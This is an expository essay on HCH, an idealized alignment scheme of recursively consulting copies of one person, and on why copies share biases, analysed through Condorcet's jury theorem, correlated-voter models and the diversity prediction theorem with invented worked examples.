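# Correlated errors when every deliberator is a copy of one human

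## A tree made of copies of one person

HCH is an idealized procedure for answering questions in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The name is recursive, like the procedure, and stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". The AI researcher Paul Christiano described it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post he first put online in January 2016. He offered it as a precise account of what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have since treated HCH as an ideal that a trained system might approximate.

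Nobody can build a tree made of copies of one person, but it is a very clear example of a general problem with groups. A jury or committee is reliable partly because its members differ, so where one goes wrong another may not. In a tree of copies, every member is the same person. Which of that person's errors does adding copies remove, and which remain?

### The definition

Christiano starts with a man named Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine at hand. So when Hugh consults the machine, he in effect consults a copy of himself, who also has the machine and can consult another copy. HCH is the name for this whole process. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth noted that the definition covers a family of schemes, which differ in who the human is and how long each copy has to think.

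Everyone in the tree is a copy of one person, the template human, and has that person's knowledge, habits and blind spots. A node is one copy working on one question or subquestion. Nodes form a tree because each can put several subquestions to other copies, and each of those copies can do the same. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains that in the ideal version, time stops for a node while the copies below it work, so every answer seems to arrive instantly.

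### One question, down and back up

The research organization Ought has tried bounded trees of this kind with human workers. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of multiplying 351 × 5019, with 300 × 5019 as one possible subquestion. The rest of the split below is invented for illustration.

The top node finds 351 × 5019 too much to do at once, so it asks one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019. The first copy multiplies 5019 by 3 to get 15,057, then adds two zeros to get 1,505,700. The second copy still finds 51 awkward, so it asks a third for 50 × 5019 without explaining why. The third copy answers 250,950, and the second adds 5019 and reports 255,969. The top node adds the two reports and answers 1,761,669.

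Most questions divide less neatly. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of planning a holiday. One copy looks up flight prices, another finds out which places have which climates, and a third checks travel restrictions. The copy at the top then has to choose a destination. It has no arithmetic rule for weighing a cheap flight against a better climate, so it relies on the template's own taste and judgment.

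### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway raised an obvious objection in a comment on Christiano's post. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh must do the same, and the question is passed down forever without anyone working on it. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this defeats only some strategies. Hugh can answer what he is able to and split only what is too complicated. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy working on A might want three smaller lemmas, and the copy that gets the first of those may simply see the proof. The copies then pass their results back up. A copy can also report that it made no progress, and Hugh can send down a note of how finely he has already divided the problem.

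All of this works only if subquestions keep getting smaller by some measure that cannot shrink forever. Ought instead ensures that the process ends by giving each node a limited budget of calls, part of which the node passes down with every subquestion. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget is unbounded.

Without such a guarantee, the definition itself no longer works. Christiano set out the mathematics in an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be any function that takes a question and returns an answer, and let R[Q, J] be the answer a person writes down after working on Q for a few days with J on call. Doing this for every question defines a new function, R[J], which should be at least as good as J, since the person can call J as often as he likes. If R[J] = J, further reflection changes nothing, and J represents that person's considered judgment. Brouwer's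 fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J can give random answers.

The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one solution. Suppose a person answers question A by repeating the answer to B, and answers B by repeating the answer to A. Then both "yes" to both questions and "no" to both satisfy the equation. A commenter on the HCH post worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer again. Christiano conceded that if chains of questions can go on forever, HCH has a whole class of solutions even after the human is specified, and that ruling out the bad ones takes work. But if the tree ends, the template's behavior, including any randomness in it, determines the answer at the top.

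### Why anyone wanted such a tree

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment". *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on the different ways people use the concept of HCH, mentions two of the intuitions behind enlightened judgment. It should take in many perspectives on a problem, not just the most obvious one, and it should not change unless new information arrives. HCH replaces this vague notion with a definite process. If the person, time limit and question are fixed and the subquestions run out, the tree has a definite answer, even if nobody can compute it. *Epistemology of HCH* also points out that enlightened judgment is an ideal that nobody can observe, so nobody can check HCH against samples of it.

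Chess best shows the appeal of such a tree, because the tree is far better at it than the person in it. To find out whether White can force a win, a person asks whether White wins after each possible move, and so on down to checkmate, which anyone who knows the rules can recognize. Christiano argues in the considered-judgment essay that quite an ordinary player could reach perfect answers this way, given some care about games that loop.

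*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) introduced iterated amplification, a training method in which a human expert divides a question into subquestions, gives them to several copies of an AI agent and combines the replies. Training then brings the agent closer to the combined system, and the cycle repeats. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the imitation-based version of this method would reach HCH in the limit, and whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on the specific humans and the policy they follow. As *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* explains, there is no external measure of a good answer, so the standard is set by how the human combines the replies. If the human consistently makes the same mistake in combining them, that mistake becomes part of the standard.

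Christiano wrote that HCH had "plenty of problems" and that he did not know whether versions people could actually build would match the abilities of the systems underneath them. His best hope was that they would, and that they would also stay true to the human's enlightened judgment, at least if the human was "suitably prudent and wise". Even then, he thought that a more guarded human would make the system more likely to reflect that person's interests but less capable. A commenter asked what ten levels of copies could achieve if each had one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which amounts to some three million years of one person's time. The commenter remained doubtful, since one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

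The condition about prudence and wisdom matters more for correlated errors than any estimate of power. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies of the child took part. Christiano thinks adults may be different in kind, because an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. But he grants that if no such threshold separates adults from children, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will get the wrong answer too, though perhaps a much wiser one than they would have given unaided. The chess case does not settle the matter, because the rules of chess define a win and political economy has no equivalent test.

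Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rival ideal, coherent extrapolated volition, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It is roughly what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. It draws on many people by design, and Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating the person someone would become by making decisions alone.

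### Slips and prejudices

Nora, an invented person, keeps the accounts of a village sports club. She occasionally makes addition mistakes. She also distrusts every stranger, whatever they are like.

If a hundred copies of Nora add up the same column of receipts, most get the total right, while a few get different wrong totals, some too high and some too low. These mistakes are random error, which varies between copies that face the same question and can therefore cancel. When asked whether a newcomer to the village, who is in fact honest, can safely hold the key to the cash box, all hundred copies say no. This is shared bias, an error that every copy makes in the same direction on a given question, so asking more copies does not remove it.

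Psychologists make the same distinction using the terms bias and noise. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the error. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describe teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each team sharing one rifle. One team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye, while another's land close together but well off target, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Copies of Nora share any bias she has, just as teammates share a bent sight, so adding more copies does not correct it.

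The targets are then shown from behind, with the holes visible but not the bull's-eye. Anyone can still tell which teams scatter their shots, but a tight group around the center looks just like a tight group in the wrong place. Someone who asks HCH a question is usually in the same position, since a person who already knew the answer would have little reason to ask. From a hundred matching refusals, that person can learn that Nora's view of the newcomer is steady, but not whether it is correct.

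Arithmetical mistakes can also be shared bias, though, and attitudes can include random error. If Nora learned as a child that seven eights are 54, every copy will make the same mistake. If her distrust is worse on bad days, the variation with her mood is random error, and only her average distrust is shared.

### Exact copies and copies that vary

So far the copies of Nora have been free to differ, but whether they can depends on what one means by a copy. *Implementing our considered judgment* holds both the person and the surroundings fixed, so that each consultation is "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question and a different function J. Exact copies in the same state who receive the same question, in the same words and with the same help available, will give the same answer unless chance affects the process. If one of them forgets to carry a digit, they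 all do, and the club gets a hundred identical wrong totals. Among copies that varied, the slip would have canceled out. Vaniver noted that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches; exact copies would make the same mistake in the proof each time.

Copies vary if something random affects them or if their circumstances differ. One may be tired, have just read something another has not, or receive the question in different words. Living people vary in this way too. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their two estimates differed by 71 percent on average. A tree's designer could therefore create variation on purpose, for instance by rewording a question before sending it to several copies. But this gives errors a chance to cancel only if they depend on wording, mood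 or luck, and Nora's distrust of strangers does not.

Trials with real people cannot reproduce either kind of copy. As Barnes told Filan, a tree with thirty nodes takes thirty different humans, and they bring the variety of background that HCH lacks. The trials provide some evidence about whether people can usefully divide up a question, but much less about what happens when everyone in the tree has the same blind spot.

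Extra copies might help Nora in two ways. They could all answer the same question and go by the majority, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Or they could divide the question among themselves until each part is easy, though a wrong answer low in the tree could then pass upward. Either method might catch a dropped digit, but it is much less clear how either would get the honest newcomer a key.

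## What the jury theorem requires and what copies supply

Asking many copies the same question and taking the majority answer is a good plan if Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to them. The theorem concerns a group that votes between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern form, which has two premises. Independence means that whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right. Competence means that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is above one half. If both hold, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to choose the correct answer by majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

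Majority accuracy rises quickly as voters are added. If each voter is right 69 percent of the time, the majority of three voters is right 77.1 percent of the time, the majority of nine 88.8 percent, and the majority of twenty-one 96.6 percent.

### Why the theorem holds

The probability of a correct majority approaches 1 by the law of large numbers. If a correct vote scores 1 and a wrong vote scores 0, each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Because the variances of independent votes add, the share of correct votes among N voters has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N, so it varies less around p as N grows. A wrong majority requires this share to fall below one half. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of p(1 − p)/(N(p − 1/2)²) on the probability of this, which shrinks to zero as N grows. With p at 0.69 and 101 voters, the bound is 5.9 percent, and the true probability is below 0.01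 percent.

A separate argument is needed to show that the probability rises at every step. Two voters added to a group of 2m − 1 can change the result only if the group was split as evenly as possible. Two wrong votes then overturn a correct majority of one, and two right votes overturn a wrong majority of one. Subtracting the probability of the first event from that of the second gives a net gain of C × (p(1 − p))^m × (2p − 1), where C is the number of ways to choose m voters out of 2m − 1. The gain is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below one half, in which case larger groups are more likely to be wrong.

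Copies are all equally competent, so they satisfy part of the jury theorem's premises better than any real jury. In a group of distinct people, additional members may be less competent than the existing ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. Copies, however, have trouble satisfying the independence premise.

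### Voters who never meet

Votes can be correlated even when a secret ballot keeps voters from influencing one another. Jurors who have never spoken to each other have still heard the same witness. If the witness lied convincingly, most of them are probably wrong, so learning that one juror is wrong makes it more likely that the others are too. The witness is a common cause of their votes, and the weather can be another. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives an example in which sunshine makes every juror see the good in the defendant, so their opinions are correlated even though the sun has nothing to do with guilt.

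Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, contrasts common causes with private ones, which can affect only one person's vote, such as a bad night's sleep or a lapse of attention during testimony. Errors can cancel only if private causes produce them. Distinct people have many private causes, since each juror has a different schooling, job and set of past disappointments.

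Copies of Nora, the invented bookkeeper, have very few private influences on their votes. Her schooling, her way of carrying digits and her opinion of newcomers affect every copy's vote. Only luck and differences in circumstances are private to each copy. Her mood is private only if the copies come from different days. If someone copies Nora on one bad morning and questions a hundred of these copies, the same mood pushes all hundred votes in the same direction.

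In 1989 Philip Boland and colleagues modeled shared influence as an opinion leader, whom every other voter follows with some fixed probability and otherwise ignores. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, shows that the majority still approaches certainty only if the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a voter judging alone is right. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, and this has to happen more than half the time. If p is 69 percent, the threshold is about 27.5 percent.

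Nora's copies nearly always follow her dispositions, as voters might follow a leader. As Dietrich and Spiekermann put it, a majority that blindly follows one leader is no wiser than that leader. It need not be more foolish, either. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), the economist Marcus Pivato surveys this literature and includes a model by the philosopher David Estlund in which opinion leaders make the majority more reliable. If Nora learned a sound way to check receipts, every copy uses it.

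### Holding the question fixed

According to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, events that do not affect one another are independent once their common causes are held fixed. The conditional jury theorem therefore requires the votes to be independent only given a set of facts that all the voters face. It also requires each voter to have a probability above one half of being right given those facts, whatever they are. Its conclusion is the same as Condorcet's.

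The most common version of the theorem holds fixed only which answer is correct, so a juror has to be right more often than not about guilty defendants, and also about innocent ones. Nora fails even this test. She judges dishonest newcomers very accurately, but only because she calls honest ones dishonest too.

Fixing more facts makes independence easier to defend and competence harder. Dietrich shows that judges can meet each condition without meeting both at once. They are competent on a criminal case drawn at random, because they decide most such cases correctly. Their votes are independent once the evidence and everything else they share are fixed, because nothing remains to connect them. But judges who are competent on a random case may not be competent on a particular one. If an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer, the judges may well err independently, but each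 of them is probably wrong.

The same tension affects copies, except that the fixed facts must include Nora herself. She may be right more often than not across all the questions she might be asked, but her copies are not independent across those questions, because a question that misleads one tends to mislead them all. On a single question, the copies vary independently, if they vary at all, but nothing guarantees that she is more likely to be right than wrong on that question.

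Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, resolved the tension by weakening the competence requirement. Their competence-sensitive theorem keeps independence given the facts but allows voters to be worse than a coin toss on some questions. Competence need only be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. For instance, a competence of 0.8 must be at least as common as a competence of 0.2. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their probability of being correct approaches a limit below 1, which equals the probability that the facts favor the correct answer plus half the probability that they favor neither answer.

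Dietrich and List (2004) proved an earlier result of the same form in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because extra jurors add readings of the evidence but no new evidence.

### Where a growing crowd of copies ends up

For copies, the limit follows from applying the law of large numbers to one question at a time. On a given question, a copy of Nora gives each possible answer with some probability. The copies vary independently around these probabilities, so in a large enough crowd the share giving each answer comes very close to its probability. The most common answer in the crowd is then Nora's modal answer, the one she would give most often if she met the question afresh many times. The crowd is almost certainly right if her modal answer is right and almost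 certainly wrong if it is wrong. Over many questions, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which her modal answer is right. (If two answers tie for most common, the crowd picks one of them by luck.)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, proved this for separate answers from one language model, which are a fair stand-in for copies that vary. They also tested it on 13 models with up to 30 answers per question, using how often each model gave each answer to predict the accuracy of the most common answer. Their predictions were off by about half a percentage point on average. Because they took the frequencies from the largest groups in the same experiment, the close match mainly confirms that the answers are independent once the question is fixed.

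When there are more than two options, the most common answer doesn't need a majority. Suppose Nora adds up a long column of receipts correctly on only 40 percent of attempts, and her wrong totals are scattered over dozens of different numbers. The most common answer among a large crowd of her copies will still be the correct total. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a jury theorem of this kind in 2001, in which the correct option only has to be more likely than each incorrect one. On a yes-or-no question, the correct answer does need a majority, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

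In this invented example, copies of Nora answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. Seventy percent of the questions are easy, and she is right on each of those with probability 0.9. The other 30 percent are misleading, and she is right on each of those with probability 0.2. Her competence across all the questions is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The last column is for independent voters who are each right with probability 0.69 on every question.

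| Number of voters | Copies, easy questions | Copies, misleading questions | Copies, all questions | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 70.5% | 88.8% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 70.0% | 96.6% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

A single voter from either group is right 69 percent of the time. Adding voters raises the independent group's accuracy toward certainty, but raises the copies' accuracy only to 70 percent. Nearly all of the copies' gain comes from the first two extra copies, and adding more then reverses part of it.

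Accuracy rises and then falls because the gains from voting on the easy questions run out before the losses on the misleading ones. Going from one copy to three adds 7.2 points on the easy questions and subtracts 9.6 on the misleading ones. Because there are more easy questions, overall accuracy rises by about 2.2 points. Three copies are already right on 97.2 percent of the easy questions, so more copies can add little there. On the misleading questions they are still right 10.4 percent of the time, by luck, and adding copies reduces that figure. The effect of each additional pair of voters shrinks with powers of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.16 on the misleading ones, so the losses shrink more slowly than the gains.

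Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed the same rise and fall when they took majority votes among answers from GPT-3.5, then a widely used language model, to high-school physics questions. They explained it by the mixture of easy and difficult questions. Their formula for the best number of votes gives 3.9 in Nora's case, and the nearest odd number is three. (The theorem they state for mixtures of two kinds of question seems to have an inequality the wrong way round. As printed, it would have Nora's accuracy rise forever.)

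Which premise fails depends on the version of the theorem. Nora satisfies Condorcet's competence premise, since 0.69 is above one half, but her copies violate his independence premise. Once the question is fixed, her copies are independent, but she is not competent on the misleading questions, so the conditional theorem does not apply either. The competence-sensitive theorem also does not apply, because her competence is 0.2 on 30 percent of questions and never 0.8, so it does not guarantee that larger groups do better.

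Nora would meet that last requirement if she were worse at the misleading questions. If her competence on them fell to 0.1, its mirror image, 0.9, would be more common. A single copy would then be right 66 percent of the time and three copies 68.9 percent, with accuracy climbing steadily to 70 percent as copies are added. That limit is the same as before because it depends only on whether her competence on each question is above or below one half. Raising her competence on the misleading questions from 0.2 to 0.4 through practice, or letting it fall to 0.1 through neglect, therefore makes no difference to a very large crowd. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would make the crowd right on all the misleading questions.

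### Correlation and the effective number of voters

A correlation coefficient can express how closely the copies' successes and failures go together. Take two copies who answer the same question, drawn at random from the series. Given the question they are independent, so the probability that both are right is the average of her squared competence. Subtracting p² leaves the variance of her competence across questions. Dividing by the variance of a single vote gives the correlation:

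r = (variance of competence across questions) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, the variance of competence is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.1029, and p(1 − p) is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, so r is about 0.48. If Nora were equally competent on every question, r would be 0. Exact copies are all right or all wrong together, so their r is 1. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026) note in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* that perfectly correlated jurors are equivalent to a single juror.

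Correlation breaks the step in Condorcet's proof that adds up the voters' variances. The share of correct votes among N copies has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, which approaches r × p(1 − p) rather than zero as N grows. A group of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent voters would have the same variance, so this is the effective number of voters. By this measure, three copies of Nora are equivalent to 1.5 independent voters, ten are equivalent to 1.9, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than 1/r, about 2.1. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for survey samples in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

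Since the 1980s, researchers studying correlated votes have largely tried to find how much correlation is possible before a majority stops being reliable. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that large groups still approach certainty if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato extended this to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance becomes small as the group grows. Among copies of Nora, it stays at about 0.10 however many there are. Ladha's 1993 model describes them better. It assumes only that voters are interchangeable, so that it does not matter which of them cast which vote. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such voters behave like independent voters who share one randomly drawn competence, which for copies is set by the choice of question.

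Sven Berg, and later Ladha, also modeled opinions that spread by contagion. In one model, a Pólya urn, each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color, so early draws influence all the later ones. Larger groups in this model do better than individuals but never approach certainty. Copies who vote separately are in a similar position even without contagion, because they agreed before the vote.

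The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, not how accurate the crowd is. A very large crowd of copies with an effective number of 2.1 therefore need not have an accuracy between that of two and three independent voters. That range runs from 69 percent for two voters (the same as for one, if coin tosses settle ties) to 77.1 percent for three. Nora's crowd happens to fall within it, but crowds copied from other templates with the same p and r do not.

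Suppose that another template, Omar, is always right on 46.8 percent of questions, always wrong on 8.8 percent, and almost a coin toss on the remaining 44.4 percent. His competence is about 0.69 and his correlation about 0.48, the same as Nora's. If he is right 50.1 percent of the time on each near-toss, a large enough crowd of his copies gets all of them right and reaches 91.2 percent accuracy, but if he is right 49.9 percent of the time, the crowd gets all of them wrong and falls to 46.8 percent. A theorem in Liu (2026), *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that these are the extremes for any template with this competence and correlation.

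Lowering the correlation does not always help, either. Fortuna and Bertalanič turned up the setting that makes one language model's answers more random. This reduced the correlation but left the accuracy of the most common answer unchanged, because the extra variation produced different wrong answers.

However, r does limit how much voting can change accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič proved that, on yes-or-no questions, a vote among any very large number of copies can raise or lower accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), which is also how often two copies disagree. In both Nora's case and Omar's, this is 22.2 percent, exactly the distance from 69 percent to either of Omar's extremes. Someone can therefore estimate the most that voting could change accuracy by putting each question to two copies and counting disagreements, without knowing any correct answers.

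### What agreement among copies is worth

Twenty witnesses who tell the same story are more convincing than one if they did not get it from each other. If independent voters are each right 69 percent of the time, three matching answers to a yes-or-no question are right with probability 91.7 percent, and ten with probability 99.97 percent. At the other extreme, a thousand matching answers from exact copies are right with probability 69 percent, the same as a single answer.

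Copies that vary fall between these extremes or, surprisingly, outside them. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is the probability that all the copies are right, divided by the probability that they all agree. The next table shows the results for three values of Nora's competence on the misleading questions, with her competence on the easy ones fixed at 0.9.

| Copies, all agreeing | Competence 0.2 on misleading questions | Competence 0.1 | Competence 0.05 |
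|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 70.0% | 57.6% |
| 20 | 96.1% | 70.0% | 44.2% |

If Nora's competence on misleading questions is 0.2, agreement among her copies is good evidence that their answer is right, because she is more consistent when she is right than when she is wrong. Her copies give her modal answer 90 percent of the time on easy questions and 80 percent of the time on misleading ones, so twenty matching answers suggest that the question was easy. If her competence on misleading questions is 0.1, she is equally consistent on both kinds, and agreement is no evidence of which kind the question was. If it is 0.05, she is more consistent when she is wrong, and unanimity among sixteen or more copies makes the answer more likely to be wrong than right.

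This also means a majority vote is not always the best use of copies. In the original example, a very large crowd splits 90 to 10 on easy questions and 80 to 20 on misleading ones. Someone who knew this could follow the majority when the split is 90 to 10 and the minority when it is 80 to 20, and be right every time. Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman pointed out in 1984 that, with some patterns of correlation, such a rule can beat the majority, even though extra votes for an answer sometimes count against it. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly argue against the idea of systematic incompetence, since voters who learn that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments.

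But Nora could reverse her judgments only if she knew which ones to reverse, and finding that out requires testing her on questions whose answers someone already knows. Dietrich explains that when nearly all the voters choose the same answer, an observer can infer only that their competence on that question is close to either 1 or 0. Dietrich and List concluded that if a conviction requires enough certainty, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt from shared evidence. If Nora's competence on misleading questions is 0.1, no number of matching copies can raise anyone's confidence above 70 percent.

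When a hundred copies of Nora refuse the newcomer a key, their refusal is about as reliable as Nora's past judgments of newcomers. If the club has let in thirty people she distrusted and twenty-eight of them proved honest, a hundred refusals are no better a reason to lock the cash box than one.

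## What the diversity prediction theorem says about copies

When the answer to a question is a number, such as how many people will come to the village fête, copies can average their estimates instead of voting. The social scientist Scott Page popularized an equation for this case, the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of its members − prediction diversity

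Prediction diversity is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from the group's mean. It cannot be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the members' average squared error.

In *Leveraging Diversity*, Page applies the equation to visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth, which Francis Galton analyzed in 1907. The guesses had an average squared error of 2,956.0, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 54 pounds, and a prediction diversity of 2,955.4. The difference, 0.6, is the squared error of the mean guess, so the mean guess was off by less than a pound.

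### Why the identity holds

Let s be one member's estimate, c the group's mean and θ the true value. The member's error is the distance from the estimate to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth, so s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ). Squaring both sides gives:

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

When we average this over all the members, the middle term vanishes, because c − θ is the same for everyone and the differences s − c average to zero. The average squared error therefore equals prediction diversity plus the squared error of the mean, which is Page's equation rearranged. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows that this is a case of Pythagoras's theorem. Krogh and Vedelsby had published the same identity for groups of neural networks in 1994.

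The derivation assumes nothing about where the estimates come from. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, note that the estimates need not be independent. The equation holds for copies, for people who looked at each other's answers, and even for unrelated numbers, such as house numbers treated as guesses of an ox's weight. Copies therefore cannot violate its premises, although they do violate those of the jury theorem. But because the equation is true of every group, it cannot by itself show whether a group is wise or foolish.

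### Three groups with the same question

In this invented example, three groups of three estimate how many people will come to the fête. The correct answer is 100. The first group is three copies of Nora, the club's bookkeeper. The second is three different people, and the third is three different people who all remember the poor turnout in last year's rain.

| Group | Estimates | Average squared error | Prediction diversity | Squared error of the mean |
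|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Nora | 78, 80, 82 | 402.7 | 2.7 | 400 |
| Distinct people | 80, 105, 130 | 441.7 | 416.7 | 25 |
| Distinct people with a shared bias | 70, 85, 85 | 450 | 50 | 400 |

Nora's copies have the lowest average error of the three groups, but they differ so little that averaging their answers removes less than 1 percent of that error. If they were exact copies and all answered 80, diversity would be zero, and a group of any size would be exactly as wrong as one copy.

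The distinct people are slightly worse individually, and one misses by 30, further than any copy. But one estimate is too low and two are too high, so their errors largely cancel, and their mean misses by only 5.

The people who remember the rain have almost nineteen times the diversity of the copies, but their mean is just as wrong. Their diversity and average squared error are both 47.3 higher than the copies', so the extra diversity only offsets the extra error. All of their estimates are too low, so there are no overestimates to balance them.

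### What remains as copies are added

The identity describes estimates that a group has already made. Predicting what more copies would achieve requires an expected error. Suppose that Nora's estimates on a given question vary around their own average with variance σ², and that this average differs from the truth by b, her bias. The expected squared error of one copy is then b² + σ². If n copies vary independently, their expected diversity is σ²(1 − 1/n). Subtracting this from the error of one copy gives:

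expected squared error of the mean of n copies = b² + σ²/n

As n grows, σ²/n shrinks to zero and b² stays the same. The mean of the copies' estimates converges on Nora's average estimate, just as their vote converges on her modal answer.

The next table applies the formula to two tasks. Nora's attendance estimates are consistent but far too low, with a bias of −20 and a standard deviation of 2. When she guesses by eye how many raffle tickets are in a drum, her guesses vary widely but are nearly right on average, with a bias of −2 and a standard deviation of 20.

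| Number of copies | Expected squared error, attendance | Expected squared error, raffle tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | 404 |
| 3 | 401.3 | 137.3 |
| 10 | 400.4 | 44 |
| 100 | 400.04 | 8 |
| Very many | 400 | 4 |

One copy is equally inaccurate on both tasks, but additional copies remove 99 percent of the error on the raffle tickets and 1 percent on attendance. Someone who knew only how wrong Nora usually is could not predict whether copying her would help.

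*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result about groups of prediction models. If the members differ only by chance, combining them does not reduce bias, and their expected diversity cannot exceed their average variance. Diversity among copies can therefore cancel only the error that their own variation introduced.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, observed this with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it answer each of a set of difficult science questions 320 times, and averaged the probabilities it gave in groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

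The formula for copies assumes that they vary independently once the question is fixed. Page gives a more general version, b² + σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance, where the covariance measures how much the members' chance errors move together. Suppose that 300 of the 400 units of variance in Nora's raffle guesses come from her mood that day. If all the copies are made on one morning, they share that mood, and the expected squared error of a very large group is 304. If they are made on many different mornings, it is 4. For exact copies, the covariance equals the whole variance, so the expected squared error stays at 404 however large the group is.

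### Why more diversity is not always better

In Page's equation, group error equals average error minus diversity, so more diversity means less group error if average error stays the same. Romaniega argues that it usually does not, because average error and diversity depend on the same estimates. In one of Romaniega's examples, diversity more than triples and the squared error of the mean becomes over forty times larger.

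Romaniega also shows that sufficiently accurate members guarantee an accurate group, but diversity does not. The group's squared error can't exceed its members' average squared error. That average can't be smaller than the group's diversity, so a very diverse group must include some very inaccurate members.

Copies illustrate this objection. Suppose a designer raises the standard deviation of Nora's attendance estimates from 2 to 20 without changing their average. In a very large group, diversity rises from 4 to 400, but average squared error rises by the same amount, from 404 to 800, so the squared error of the mean is still 400. In a group of three, the squared error of the mean rises from 401.3 to 533.3. Deliberate variation helps copies if it moves their average estimate closer to the truth or gives them separate random errors instead of a shared one, as when the copies come from different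 mornings, but extra noise does neither.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) therefore distinguishes the spread of a group's estimates from a low correlation between its members' errors. Douven also agrees that the identity cannot show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. The estimates of Nora's noisier copies are widely spread, but each copy still starts from an estimate 20 too low.

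In a passage from *The Diversity Bonus* that Romaniega quotes, Page writes that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals. But in a lecture, Page attributed the madness of crowds to like-minded people who are all wrong, reasoning that a large group error requires a large average error and little diversity. Romaniega replies that it does not require little diversity, since a very diverse group can still be very wrong if its average error is large enough. Romaniega is right about crowds in general, but Page's explanation fits a biased crowd of copies exactly.

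### Candies, paper and pages

Nobre and Fontanari tested whether diversity goes with accuracy in practice. Science and engineering students at the University of São Paulo guessed the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book, without consulting each other.

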